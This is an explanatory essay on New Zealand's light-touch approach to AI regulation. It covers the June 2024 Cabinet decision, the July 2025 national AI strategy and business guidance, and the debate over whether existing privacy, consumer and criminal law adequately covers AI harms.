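# New Zealand's light-touch approach to AI: the 2024 Cabinet decision and the 2025 national strategy

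## What ministers decided about AI in June 2024, and why

New Zealand governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through general law, such as its privacy and consumer statutes, and has no standalone AI Act. Ministers chose this approach in June 2024, and the government based its first national AI strategy on it in July 2025.

The 2024 decision followed New Zealand's usual process for government policy. A minister signs a Cabinet paper, a written proposal that officials draft and other departments comment on. A committee of ministers considers it, and the committee's secretary records their decisions in a minute. Full Cabinet then normally confirms those decisions. Ministers who "agree" to something in a minute commit the government to it. They "direct" departments and "invite" a colleague to act, but when they "note" a point they only acknowledge it. A Cabinet decision guides ministers and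 departments but is not legislation. It gives the public no new rights or duties, and a later Cabinet can reverse it.

Judith Collins, a former leader of the centre-right National Party, was the minister responsible for the 2024 paper. She held the Science, Innovation and Technology and Digitising Government portfolios in the coalition that took office in November 2023. In an interview with the public broadcaster RNZ, published as *AI for school tutoring, instant medical analysis part of NZ's future* (2024), she called herself an AI optimist and compared resisting the technology to trying to stop the wind. She thought existing privacy and digital identity laws could deal with voice-cloning scams and deepfakes, but said the government was "always willing to regulate" in the public interest.

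Work on AI policy began before Collins was appointed. *NZ organisations risk being left behind in Artificial Intelligence plans* (Williams, 2021) reported that a Labour minister, David Clark, had that year described an AI strategy as a core priority of the government's plan for the digital technology industry. On 24 July 2023 the Labour Cabinet directed the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) to work with other departments on a cross-agency AI programme and to report back by early 2024. The minute, released as MBIE's *Additional Item* (2023), set a wide scope, from economic and social development to national security, and took no position on whether AI needed its own law. Labour lost office that year. The briefing titles in MBIE's *Science, Innovation and Technology* show that on 1 December 2023 officials advised Collins on closing the industry plan programme. They introduced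 her to AI policy two weeks later, and in March 2024 discussed her expectations for an AI Cabinet paper.

### The decision of 26 June

The Cabinet Economic Policy Committee made the decision on 26 June 2024 (reference ECO-24-MIN-0119). Nicola Willis, the finance minister, chaired a meeting of fifteen ministers and one other MP. Those present included Winston Peters and David Seymour, the leaders of the two smaller coalition parties. The ministry dates Cabinet's own agreement to July, which fits the usual practice of full Cabinet confirming committee decisions. RNZ had requested a Cabinet paper on AI under the Official Information Act, the 1982 law that lets anyone request government documents, but was refused because the policy was still under consideration. MBIE published the paper and minute on 25 July as *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

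Collins organised her proposal into five domains. The committee treated them quite differently:

| Domain | Agreed | Directed or invited | Noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic approach | A proportionate, risk-based approach to regulation, using existing mechanisms in preference to a standalone AI Act; promotion of the OECD AI Principles | None | Wider use of AI can help deliver better outcomes |
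| Public services | Encouragement for agencies to adopt AI while managing the risks | None | The Government Chief Digital Officer's leading role |
| The economy | None | Agencies to send MBIE their contributions by the end of August 2024; Collins to return with a cross-portfolio work programme by September | MBIE's part in developing that programme, with the Department of Internal Affairs |
| International rules | None | The foreign ministry to lead advice on which initiatives to prioritise | None |
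| National security | None | None | Existing work on sensitive technologies can coordinate with the AI work |

Only three of the minute's twelve items are agreements, and only one of those concerns regulation. In it, ministers agreed that regulation of AI should be "proportionate and risk-based" and come only "where needed". Existing mechanisms are to be used "in preference to" an AI Act, though the wording does not rule one out.

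Collins went further in the body of her paper, where she proposed a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach" and argued that ministers should consider intervening only to unlock innovation or address acute risks. Neither "light-touch" nor the acute-risk threshold is in the minute that MBIE released, because Collins had left both out of her formal recommendations. The difference is easy to miss. The law firm Buddle Findlay, for example, told businesses in its *Regulatory Update Cabinet Paper On Strategic Approach To Work On AI* that they could take assurance from "explicit directions" that regulation should be light-touch. Ministers did not formally agree to the term "light-touch" until 2025.

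The committee made one substantive addition to Collins's draft, an item noting concerns about the plan from the Privacy Commissioner, the independent official who oversees the Privacy Act. Collins's short paragraph on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs, led to no recommendation.

### The case against a standalone AI Act

Collins spread her reasons over several parts of the paper. Put together, they make an argument with five premises:

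1. Businesses are slow to adopt AI partly because they do not know what rules are coming, so a clear statement of the government's intentions will encourage them.
2. New Zealand's privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws rest largely on principles and are technology-neutral, meaning that they regulate conduct or outcomes whatever technology someone uses. The government can update them when AI exposes a problem.
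3. AI is a general-purpose technology. Rules aimed at "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" could be too broad in many settings and could hurt productivity.
4. Voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audit requirements are more agile than a new statute.
5. Other countries are already shaping international norms, and New Zealand can be a "fast follower".

Collins concluded from these premises that the government should use existing law and add to it sparingly. Uncertainty about future rules is a reason to announce a policy early, but a well-drafted AI Act would also make the rules clear to businesses. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that existing law already covers most of the issues AI raises. Collins gave that claim a few lines and did not work through how any particular statute applies to AI. Whether the claim is true became the main dispute over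 the policy.

Collins wanted to avoid rules like those in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by use, bans some, and imposes strict duties on those it classes as high-risk. She wanted to start government trials in health and education, with AI reading mammograms and tutoring children. RNZ pointed out that the EU's law would treat AI in both sectors as high-risk and require transparency, accuracy and human oversight.

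The advice to follow international norms was also imprecise, because New Zealand's partners were taking different approaches. The law firm Simpson Grierson compared them later in 2024. The EU's AI Act had come into force on 1 August. In September the Australian government proposed ten guardrails for AI, which would be mandatory in high-risk settings and might take the form of an Australian AI Act. Britain had set out five principles in 2023 and left existing regulators to apply them without new legislation, and the firm judged New Zealand's approach largely consistent with Britain's.

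### What the surveys measured

Collins offered numbers only for the premise about uncertainty. She used four surveys to argue that mistrust, low uptake and unclear rules were holding AI back, but the surveys support that diagnosis unevenly.

Matika (2023), in *New Zealand's Internet Insights 2023*, reported an online survey of 1,001 adults that the research firm Verian ran for InternetNZ in November 2023. Collins took from it that over 66% of New Zealanders were extremely or very concerned that AI might be used maliciously, go unregulated or cause unintended harm. But Verian put that question to only 701 respondents, leaving out people who felt more excited than concerned about AI and people who knew nothing about it. Of the 701, 72% were extremely or very concerned about malicious use, 72% about a lack of regulation and law, and 66% about unintended harm. That 66% is about 46% of the whole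 sample, ignoring the survey's weighting. The same report has a better figure for the general public. Verian asked all respondents about AI's impact on society, and 52% were extremely or very concerned.

The 49% figure measures uptake. In July 2023, Datacom, a technology company, commissioned a survey of 200 senior leaders in organisations with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 48% said their organisation used AI in some form and 49% said it had yet to adopt any. The sample excluded small firms, and the figures don't show why the non-users held back. Collins did not mention that 82% of the same leaders thought the government needed to introduce specific law on the use of AI within government or the public sector. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses dread new rules, although it is not a call for an economy-wide Act.

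The oldest of the four figures comes from Qrious, a data company, and dates from May 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. Collins cited it as showing that only 28% of businesses agreed they had a good understanding of AI's legal and ethical implications, though the respondents were decision-makers and analytics leaders in government and tertiary education as well as companies. It is the best evidence of the four for legal uncertainty, since people who do not understand their obligations may well hesitate. But it concerns the law as it stood, not fear of what Parliament might pass next. When Williams reported the results, Qrious's head of AI named cost and capability as the significant barriers to using AI more.

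The accounting software company Xero surveyed more than 3,000 small business owners in six countries in 2023. According to Xero's *Four In Five Small Businesses Concerned AI Development And Adoption Is Outpacing* (2023), 78% of the New Zealand owners worried that AI development and adoption were outpacing regulation. Collins listed this under regulatory uncertainty. On its face, the answer means the owners thought regulation was too slow, which is close to the opposite of fearing it. Buddle Findlay wrote at the time that the government had not made clear how it would win support for a policy of more AI and minimal regulation from people with that worry.

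None of the four figures measures whether the prospect of regulation had put a firm off using AI. Collins's other source on barriers, a 2023 Westpac report, listed skills, strategic vision, access to data and cost. Business attitudes were also changing before the government published its reassurance. Datacom's *AI Attitudes in New Zealand* dates its repeat survey to mid-July 2024, about a week before the paper came out. Datacom found that the share of leaders who called AI exciting and supported it had risen from 47% to 70% in a year. Public concern about insufficient regulation also rose, with 64% very or extremely concerned in InternetNZ's *Aotearoa Internet Insights 2025* (2025), up from 53% in 2024.

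### The OECD AI Principles

Ministers had decided not to start with a new law, so they needed some other statement of what responsible AI meant. They agreed to promote the AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. New Zealand had already adhered to the principles, and Collins described them as common ground among the country's trusted partners.

The standard has two halves. Five values apply to everyone who develops or uses AI:

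- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the law, human rights and democracy, which takes in fairness and privacy
- transparency about AI systems, and the ability to explain what they produce
- systems that are robust, secure and safe
- accountability among those who develop or use them

The five recommendations for governments are to invest in research and development, foster an ecosystem in which AI can grow, shape an enabling policy environment that works across borders, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. The OECD adopted a revised text in May 2024, the month before the committee met.

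An appendix to the paper MBIE released describes the principles as "soft law". Countries that sign up to them are strongly expected to follow them, and the OECD reviews their progress, but nobody enforces them. A New Zealander harmed by an opaque automated decision cannot sue under the transparency principle, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty unless it has also broken a statute. The committee's decision did not change this, since ministers agreed only to promote the principles as "a key direction". The principles also do not favour existing law over an AI Act, and many EU countries have signed up to them while also applying the EU's Act.

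### The promised follow-up

The firmest deadline in the minute was for Collins to bring the committee a cross-portfolio work programme, an economy-wide plan of AI policy work, by September 2024. According to her paper, though not the minute, she had also asked MBIE for an AI roadmap for the private sector and guidance to help firms manage risk. She sought no new money, so departments had to find the resources themselves.

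The programme does not appear to have reached Cabinet in the form ministers asked for. That September Collins announced a different measure, the AI Activator, which offered businesses technical help, access to researchers and funding options (Collins, *Government Unlocking Potential Of AI*). By 2 October her officials were briefing her on the approach and timetable for an AI strategy. Later that month she said that MBIE had developed "an initial cross-portfolio" (the press release omits the noun) and that the government would consult the public on a national strategy in 2025 (Collins, *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*). So some version existed in writing. But on 7 November officials told Willis that the latest AI update to Cabinet from MBIE and the Government Chief Digital Officer had been delayed until 2025 (Public Service Commission, *Supporting AI uptake in the public service*, 2024).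 They did not say whether that update was the overdue report.

In March 2025 the ministry was still scoping the strategy and writing the guidance for firms, according to MBIE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence relating to the South Island Portfolio* (2025). Both came out that July. By then Shane Reti had taken over the science portfolio, and in MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025) he presented the strategy as putting "flesh on" the 2024 agreement. Cabinet's minute on his paper mentions the 2024 decision but not the work programme. A later plan with a similar name, the New Zealand Government's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027*, covers only the government's own use of AI.

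## The July 2025 strategy and the guidance for businesses

Cabinet approved New Zealand's first national AI strategy on 30 June 2025, and MBIE published it on 8 July. Reti, the science minister, had proposed it. The coalition had promised to publish a strategy in the second quarter, so it came out about a week late.

Reti's case for a strategy rested largely on New Zealand's international reputation. In a paper that MBIE later released, he told colleagues that New Zealand was the only OECD country without an AI strategy. It ranked 40th of 188 countries on Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index and 35th of 36 on Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy indicator. Reti believed these rankings made it harder to attract talent and investment, and he wanted to signal clearly that the country supported AI. He also noted that many such indices assess whether a country has a strategy. Publishing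 one could therefore raise New Zealand's score even if businesses had not yet changed how they worked.

Reti told officials to consult selected groups in April 2025, including universities, research institutes and industry bodies, instead of holding the public consultation that Collins had promised. The groups broadly agreed that the country needed a strategy, but many wanted more direct intervention and more investment in national capabilities and infrastructure. Reti thought businesses were best placed to decide how to use AI.

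### What Cabinet agreed

Cabinet agreed to signal a "light touch, principles-based approach" to AI. According to the minute that MBIE released, it also agreed that the strategy "will state" five commitments:

- to keep an enabling regulatory environment, with rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD"
- to work with international partners on global rules
- to give businesses guidance on AI and New Zealand law, and to amend legislation where it causes unintended problems
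- to support AI innovation and investment, including through a new institute for advanced technology
- to develop local AI skills, including through more support for science and mathematics education

The last four appear in the published strategy in some form. The first appears only in part, because MBIE promised "stable and enabling policy" but left out the comparison with other OECD countries. The full commitment still stands as a Cabinet decision, but a business that reads only the strategy will not know about it.

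It would also be hard to apply, because Cabinet did not name the countries to be compared. Elsewhere in his paper, Reti compared New Zealand with other small advanced economies. If that group included Denmark, Finland and Ireland, which are all subject to the EU's AI Act, New Zealand could add much more regulation and still keep its promise. It could add far less if the comparison were with Australia and Britain, neither of which had passed an AI Act.

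The strategy had no fund of its own. Cabinet noted that departments would pay for related work from their existing budgets ("within baselines") or from separate appropriations. Reti proposed no changes to the law, so officials did not have to analyse the regulatory impact.

### Adopting AI instead of building it

MBIE's *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mainly encourages businesses to use AI, with much less emphasis on building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, on which companies build other products. MBIE argued that developing one often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes huge datasets, which large technology companies mostly control. Economies of scale favour big countries and firms. New Zealand businesses can use the resulting models without bearing the full cost of development, and can adapt them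 to fields the country knows well, such as farming and healthcare. They can also start without waiting for a local AI industry to mature.

This is a good argument against trying to compete with OpenAI or Google, but a weaker one against other public investment, since a government that doesn't train a foundation model can still pay for computing capacity, datasets or applied research. MBIE accepted that New Zealand would keep developing some AI of its own, and gave examples such as Halter, which makes AI-linked wearable devices for cattle. MBIE said little about the risk of relying on a few foreign suppliers.

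MBIE also argued that government support raises adoption, on the grounds that countries with clear AI strategies "consistently outperform" those with fragmented or restrictive approaches. It cited a 2023 cluster analysis from Brookings, an American think tank. Cluster analysis groups similar cases, and cannot by itself show that a strategy caused a country to do better.

### The four barriers

MBIE named four barriers to adoption and offered an action for each.

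| Barrier | Evidence or concern | Action | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory uncertainty | Some businesses are unsure how existing laws apply and what may follow | A light-touch, principles-based approach, with updates to existing law as needed | The "light-touch" wording; the preference for existing law dates from 2024 |
| Perceived complexity, ethics and risk | Businesses worry about expertise, privacy, security and bias | Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses | The guidance |
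| Lack of understanding and perceived value | 97% of workers had heard of AI but only 34% could clearly explain it | Publishing the strategy | The strategy |
| Lack of skills | 43% of non-users gave lack of expertise as their main reason | University courses, tuition subsidies, company training and help for business mentors | The help for mentors, which MBIE was still exploring in May |

The third action is circular, because an owner who cannot see what AI would do for the business is unlikely to find out from a national strategy. The publicity may still have prompted some owners to look into it.

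The action on skills consists mostly of things that universities, companies and the government were already doing. MBIE cited funding from Budget 2025, including $213 million for tuition and training subsidies and $64 million for science, technology and other priority subjects, but did not say how much would go to AI. In *NZ's AI Strategy*, a set of slides from Victoria University of Wellington, Knott likewise summarised the proposed solution as existing courses, including the university's own.

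Much of the rest of the strategy also describes earlier programmes. Changes to the investor visa had taken effect on 1 April, and a $12 million research programme with Singapore dated from 2024. MBIE also mentioned a $71 million investment in advanced technology, but described its purpose as exports based on cryogenics, superconductors, magnets and processed materials. The largest AI-specific sum, $611 million, is an estimate of total spending since 2019 on AI-related projects approved for a research tax incentive. The incentive is a 15% credit, so the government's share would be about $92 million if all of that spending qualified.

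The only new measures are the strategy itself, the guidance and modest help for mentors. In MBIE's one-page summary, the three "key actions" are light-touch policy, the guidance and raising awareness.

### The $76 billion forecast and the small-business gap

Reti wrote in his foreword that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, or over 15% of GDP. MBIE credited the figure to a 2024 Microsoft report, though its drafts had also credited Accenture, a consulting firm. Reti gave Cabinet a more cautious figure, "up to $75 billion", and explained that the 15% was measured against a baseline forecast. The one-page summary omits the source and doesn't specify that the figure is only for generative AI.

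Microsoft sells generative AI and Accenture advises companies on adopting it, so both have a commercial interest in a high forecast. The drafts also included an estimate by the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research (NZIER) and Spark, a telecommunications company, that a 20% increase in the use of advanced digital technologies could grow GDP by 1.15% to 2.08% a year. The two forecasts measure different things and do not contradict each other, but MBIE kept only the more striking one.

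MBIE had better evidence that small businesses were behind. In a 2024 survey by NZIER and Spark, 68% of small and medium-sized firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. In the Australian government's tracker, 38% of such firms were not planning to adopt AI. The gap is wide, but its exact size is uncertain because the surveys asked different questions and MBIE took the Australian number from a page dated June 2025, about nine months after Spark published its results. A firm might also use a free chatbot but have no plans to invest in AI.

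### What changed between the drafts and the final text

Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, asked for the drafts under the Official Information Act six days after the strategy came out. MBIE (2025) sent him the two most widely shared versions on 5 September. They have the same main title as the published strategy but are quite different documents.

| Element | April draft | May draft | Published strategy |
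|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Five OECD policy recommendations, plus public services and healthcare | Same as April | Four barriers to adoption |
| Regulatory approach | Proportionate and risk-based | Proportionate and risk-based | Light-touch and principles-based |
| Table of actions with dates | Yes | Yes, with responsible agencies | No |
| Success indicators | None | Four | None |
| Refresh of the actions in 2026 | No | Yes | No |
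| National security section | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possible copyright review | From 2027 | From 2027 | No |

The four indicators in MBIE's May draft were research tax incentive funding for AI, private-sector use of AI, enrolment in relevant tertiary courses, and New Zealand's place on the Oxford Insights index. None had a numerical target, so they would have shown only the direction of change, but the public could still have used them to check progress. Two days after the strategy was published, Mace (2025) reported in *Govt’s AI ‘strategy’ is nothing of the sort, says tech sector* that leading technology figures had complained that the strategy lacked measurable goals.

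MBIE's April draft already contained the security section, which officials used to warn that hostile states, criminals and terrorists could exploit AI, and to set out work with intelligence agencies and foreign partners. The published strategy treats security mainly as a concern for individual businesses. On copyright, MBIE replaced the possible review with a promise to monitor international developments.

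Other cuts have had less attention. In May, MBIE wrote that the government was "actively exploring" risk-based regulation of AI medical technology. The final text profiles three medical AI companies but does not mention that work. MBIE also removed a passage on how AI was already displacing some job tasks, and its plan to monitor the labour market with unions and employers. Neither omission proves that the work stopped, and Reti's Cabinet paper still included the monitoring.

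The emphasis on adoption over development was a late addition. In May, the government's stated aim was for more organisations to "use, deploy and design AI", and the first of the May draft's five principles was research and development. Reti's Cabinet paper gave the strategy a title close to the drafts', and Cabinet noted that the strategy's framework was the five OECD policy recommendations. So ministers probably considered a text closer to the May draft than to the one MBIE published eight days later. Cabinet had authorised Reti to make only "minor amendments", and MBIE did not explain the changes in its letter to Lensen.

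Officials used AI to help with the writing. MBIE told Lensen that staff received licences for Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, around May 2025 and used it to compare documents, generate ideas and rewrite passages. They also used it to summarise the consultation feedback and then checked the summaries against the raw data, according to Rae (2025), an MBIE manager. One summary in the MBIE chat history recorded overall support for the strategy and the criticism that it was "not ambitious enough".

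### The guidance for businesses

Reti told Cabinet that the guidance would be "as practically important as the strategy is symbolically important". MBIE's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence guidance for businesses* is voluntary and covers every kind of business, including sole traders and non-profits. Most of it is for firms that use AI systems, since few New Zealand firms develop their own. The guidance still uses the 2024 wording for the national policy, a "proportionate risk based approach", although the companion strategy uses the new wording.

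MBIE's *About this guidance* divides the material into three layers:

1. **Purpose.** A business decides why it wants AI, what principles it will follow and how it will monitor the results.
2. **Business foundations.** It adapts what it already has, such as its legal compliance, purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy, staff training and communication with customers.
3. **The AI system.** It considers training data, testing, the quality of outputs and where people need to stay involved.

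For small firms, MBIE's *Quickstart* reduces the guidance to six steps on one sheet: be clear how AI can help, pick a suitable tool, assess the risks, protect information, build skills, and be accountable and open about using AI. MBIE leaves businesses to judge which parts of the guidance matter to them.

The guidance does not replace the law. MBIE's *Governance and accountability* includes a table of statutes that may apply, with a short example for most of them. It also describes a fictional case in which three thermostat companies separately buy the same pricing software. The software pools their private data and recommends prices, which rise together. Although the companies never discuss prices with each other, they risk breaching the Commerce Act's ban on cartels, and a breach can lead to prison. The case shows how a firm could get into serious trouble under an old law by buying an ordinary-looking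 product.

### A small firm and its chatbot

Suppose an eight-person company that sells and installs heat pumps wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions after hours. Following the quickstart, the owner first decides what the chatbot is for. It will handle bookings and simple product questions, and staff will deal with refunds and faults.

Next she compares suppliers. A tool that the company controls is likely to be more secure than a public one, though a public one may be easier to obtain. She uses MBIE's *AI procurement checklist* to ask where the supplier stores customers' messages, whether it obtained its training data lawfully, and what it will do if the system fails or someone attacks it. She runs a trial before committing.

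Customers will type in their names and addresses, so the Privacy Act applies and the company must have a privacy officer. The chatbot may also hallucinate, or invent an answer. If it wrongly tells a customer that there is no remedy for a broken heat pump, the company may have misled the customer in breach of the Fair Trading Act, and it would still owe whatever the Consumer Guarantees Act requires. The owner therefore tests the chatbot on warranty questions and has it pass difficult ones to staff. She tells her team when a person needs to step in, as business.govt.nz's *Know your privacy responsibilities* also advises.

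Before launch, she adds a notice telling customers they are dealing with AI, and gives them a way to report mistakes or complain. MBIE's *AI transparency for deployers checklist* includes both. She also keeps a record of errors and decides in advance what would make her switch the chatbot off.

The company must comply with privacy and consumer law whether or not the owner has read the guidance. The questions to suppliers, the trial, the AI notice and the error log are good practice under the guidance, and she could skip them without breaching it. The quickstart gives her a sensible order of work, but it is less help with the uncertainty that the strategy was meant to reduce, because the table of statutes lists laws to consider but has little on how they apply to a chatbot. MBIE recommends professional legal advice on that where needed.

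### Delivery and uptake since July 2025

The strategy's clearest product is the guidance for businesses, which MBIE published as a companion document. In MBIE's *Continuing the conversation*, officials say they hope to improve the guidance in partnership with businesses. MBIE has also cited a new privacy code on biometric technology, such as facial recognition, as an example of adapting existing law to AI. But the independent Privacy Commissioner issued the code, so it is not a product of the strategy.

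There is no good reason to credit the strategy with a rise in business uptake. Among the larger organisations that Datacom surveys, use of AI rose from 48% to 67% between 2023 and 2024, before the strategy existed, and software companies have continued to add AI to products that businesses already use. A higher figure after July 2025 would therefore show only that adoption had continued. Stronger evidence of the strategy's effect would be small firms closing the gap with Australia, or new users naming the guidance or the government's policy as a reason they started.

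## The dispute over whether existing law is enough

The government claims that existing law covers most of the problems AI causes. That claim holds up well for facial recognition in shops and chatbots that mislead customers, less well for pricing software, and poorly for sexual deepfakes.

### A supermarket that scans faces

Suppose a supermarket wants a camera at its door to compare every customer's face with a watchlist of people who have attacked its staff. The images are personal information, so the Privacy Act 2020 applies. Under the Act's general principles, the supermarket may collect only what it needs for a lawful purpose. It must tell people what it is doing, avoid unreasonable intrusion, keep the data secure and take reasonable steps to check that the data is accurate before acting on it.

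None of those principles is specific to facial recognition, but the Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, was able to use them to assess a trial of live facial recognition in 25 Foodstuffs North Island supermarkets. In June 2025 he found that the trial had complied with the Act. The company had limited its watchlist to serious offenders, deleted almost all other images within a minute and had two trained staff check each match. Webster still wanted improvements before any permanent or wider use.

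His Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, which took effect that November, is more specific. It covers automated systems that recognise or classify people by their faces, voices, fingerprints and similar traits. Before switching on the camera, the supermarket must have reasonable grounds to believe that scanning will work and that less intrusive methods would not. It must weigh the benefits against the risk to privacy, including the cultural effects on Māori, and put safeguards in place. It must also tell customers clearly that it is scanning them and why. The code places restrictions on inferring people's emotions, or characteristics such as ethnicity, from biometrics.

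MBIE cites the code as an example of existing law adapting to AI because Webster could make it without a new statute. The Privacy Act lets him issue codes that adjust its principles for a technology or industry, and those codes have the force of law. A customer who thinks the supermarket has broken the rules can complain to him and later go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award damages.

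The code is good evidence that privacy law can adapt, but weaker evidence about other laws or the government's policy. Webster released a draft in April 2024, two months before ministers chose their approach, and he has no power to write similar codes on copyright or unsafe products. The penalties are also light. In 2020 Parliament capped fines under the Act at $10,000 and limited them to a few offences, such as defying a compliance notice.

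### Chatbots and pricing software

A business can breach the Fair Trading Act without meaning to mislead anyone, so it is responsible for its chatbot's mistakes much as it would be for a sales assistant's.

The Commerce Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, took the same view in guidance from November 2026. According to Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026), the commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, told businesses that they remain accountable for outcomes whether people, algorithms or AI systems make the decisions. She said the commission was concerned with AI's effects on consumers, competition and markets, and was not trying to regulate AI itself. It wants boards to keep track of where their companies use AI and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The guidance applies two 1986 statutes, the Fair Trading Act and the Commerce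 Act, to AI, much as Collins had described technology-neutral law working.

Pricing is a harder case for existing law. A business can generally charge what it likes as long as it does not mislead people about the price. The Commerce Act's cartel ban applies when competitors reach a contract, arrangement or understanding to fix prices. If competitors all feed their data into the same pricing service, as in MBIE's thermostat example, a court might find an understanding between them.

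But suppose each company buys different software, and each program learns by trial and error that following a rival's price rise earns more. Customers pay more, yet nobody has agreed to anything, so the cartel ban would be hard to apply. This gap in the law is older than AI, since managers can lawfully watch and match a rival's prices. But software can do it constantly, across thousands of products, which could make the gap matter more.

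### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of a real person naked or in a sexual act. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, explained in the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation* why two existing laws are poorly suited to dealing with this harm.

The Crimes Act offences for intimate visual recordings require the victim to have been somewhere she could reasonably expect privacy, but a deepfake shows a scene that never happened, so there was no such place. The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 can deal with some abusive material after someone posts it, but Parliament did not design it for tools that automate abuse or copy it across hundreds of accounts. Under its general offence, prosecutors must also prove that the person who posted the material intended to cause harm and caused it. The offence may therefore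 not cover someone who posts a deepfake as a joke, and it does not cover someone who makes one without posting it.

Laura McClure, an MP for Seymour's ACT Party, has proposed the Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill, which would make non-consensual deepfake pornography an offence. It passed its first reading on 20 May 2026 and was still before a select committee in late October, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). It had not become law by the November election, and the new Parliament would have to reinstate it before it could proceed.

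Supporters of the government's approach can fairly point out that Parliament doesn't need an AI Act to close this gap. It can amend existing statutes, which is what ministers said they would do when AI exposed a problem. But a backbench MP, not a minister, proposed the amendment, and victims remain poorly protected until it passes.

### Automated decisions about people

Ministers have been more active in changing the law to allow automation, including an amendment that lets the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, make automated decisions. The Privacy Act's accuracy rules and the Human Rights Act's ban on discrimination still give some protection to a person who loses a benefit this way. But people in New Zealand have no general right to have a human make a decision or review an automated one, while EU data protection law gives people a qualified right.

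Whether there should be such a right is partly a question of values. Officials could measure whether software makes fewer mistakes than staff, but even if it does, some people will think it wrong for the state to cut off someone's income without a person considering the case. Labour and the Green Party, both in opposition, want more human involvement, but to different degrees. Labour's *AI in New Zealand's Interests Action Plan* (2026) promises that a person will remain accountable when a government decision affects someone's access to a service, though that person might be a manager who never looks at individual cases. The Green Party would ban fully automated public-service decisions that could substantively affect someone's life.

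### The Privacy Commissioner's position

Webster has agreed with ministers that New Zealand does not yet need an AI law, but he has not agreed that existing law is good enough. In the 2024 Cabinet paper that MBIE released, his main complaint was about speed. Organisations were already making decisions about AI without clear guidance on managing the risks, and he thought this was driving public concern. He wanted officials to work out how existing rules apply to AI, which would help show whether those rules needed strengthening. He also wanted Cabinet to see a full draft of the work programme earlier than planned.

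Webster had already convened a Digital Regulators Forum, whose members included MBIE and the Commerce Commission. The forum agreed to explore guidance for businesses on existing regulations "in the near term". MBIE published its business guidance a year later, and the commission published its own nearly two and a half years after the Cabinet decision.

In 2025 Webster's office asked for his comment to go into Reti's Cabinet paper, which MBIE also released. He again saw no need for specific AI regulation "at this stage", and thought the strategy covered the potential benefits of AI well. But he thought it missed the chance to fully consider risks and public concerns. He wrote that he was "yet to see work analysing where existing regulations work well", or where gaps in safeguards drive public concern. He did not claim that no such work existed, but officials had consulted his office on both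 Cabinet papers, so he was well placed to hear of it.

Webster also referred to "known regulatory gaps" that put New Zealand behind peer nations in AI readiness. He did not list them, but suggested updating the Privacy Act as one achievable near-term step.

To show why this mattered, he cited a survey of 47 countries by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. New Zealanders were the least likely to report high acceptance of AI, and four in five did not see current regulation as adequate. The survey measured opinion, and many respondents may not have known what the law already covers, so it cannot show that the law has gaps. It is better evidence against the government's strategy for raising uptake. If people distrust AI because they think nobody is regulating it, a public promise of light-touch regulation could make them more wary.

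Reti answered that the government could update existing frameworks "based on evidence". Officials can do that only if someone looks for the evidence, and Webster had not seen anyone doing so.

### The critics and their remedies

When the strategy came out, Lensen argued in the Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released* that principles are "not nearly sufficient" to reduce harm, bias and inequity. He wanted clear legislation and well-resourced enforcement. His argument is strong against the OECD AI Principles, which nobody enforces, but weaker against the government's whole position, because ministers also rely on privacy and consumer laws that are binding and have regulators. Neither Cabinet paper establishes whether those regulators have enough money and power.

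Collin Bjork, a communication lecturer at Massey University, called the announcement a "nothing burger". He objected that some of New Zealand's legislation was out of date and that other countries had done more to regulate the large technology companies that also dominate AI. The deepfake case supports him. Ministers could reply by pointing to the government's proposed online safety bill, which would set a minimum age for social media. On this point the two sides differ mostly over how fast the law is being updated.

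Adrian Clark, who teaches product design at the University of Canterbury, was more favourable. He called the strategy a sensible way to increase adoption and agreed that New Zealand should not compete with large companies to build generative AI. But he was not defending the decision to avoid new legislation, and wanted more detail on ethics and on AI replacing workers. Reti also reported a positive response "on balance" from the AI Forum, an industry body, though to the strategy as a whole.

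The best defence of relying on existing law is still the ministers' argument that an early, general law could burden harmless uses of AI. In October 2026 Penny Simmonds, National's technology spokesperson, told RNZ that the strategy was proportionate to the risks and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios", News Wire reported. The deepfake bill shows the appeal of this view, because Parliament can ban a specific harm without deciding which AI systems are "high-risk". However, the argument is not a reason to delay once a harm is no longer hypothetical.

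More than twenty AI experts argued for regulation in an open letter, apparently in August 2025. Lensen, Mudgway and Chris McGavin, Lensen's co-director at an AI company, wrote the letter to Luxon and the Labour leader, Chris Hipkins. They wanted the two main parties to set up a national AI oversight body together. In comments to the Science Media Centre, the letter's supporters differed over what should follow. Lensen thought the EU's risk framework was a good starting point but wanted something simpler. McGavin would accept either a standalone AI Act or a revision of existing law. Ali Knott, an AI professor at Victoria University of Wellington, opposed a "home-grown" Act that tried to govern how multinational companies develop AI.

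Knott wanted an oversight body for a more practical reason. Parliament was considering a bill to make search engines negotiate with New Zealand news providers over the use of their content. Google had since begun putting AI summaries above its search results. These summaries use news content and tend to keep readers away from the news sites. That had made the bill one about AI, and Knott thought neither side of Parliament had properly recognised this. This is a good argument for coordination even if existing law is the right starting point, because someone has to notice when AI has changed the problem a law is meant to solve.

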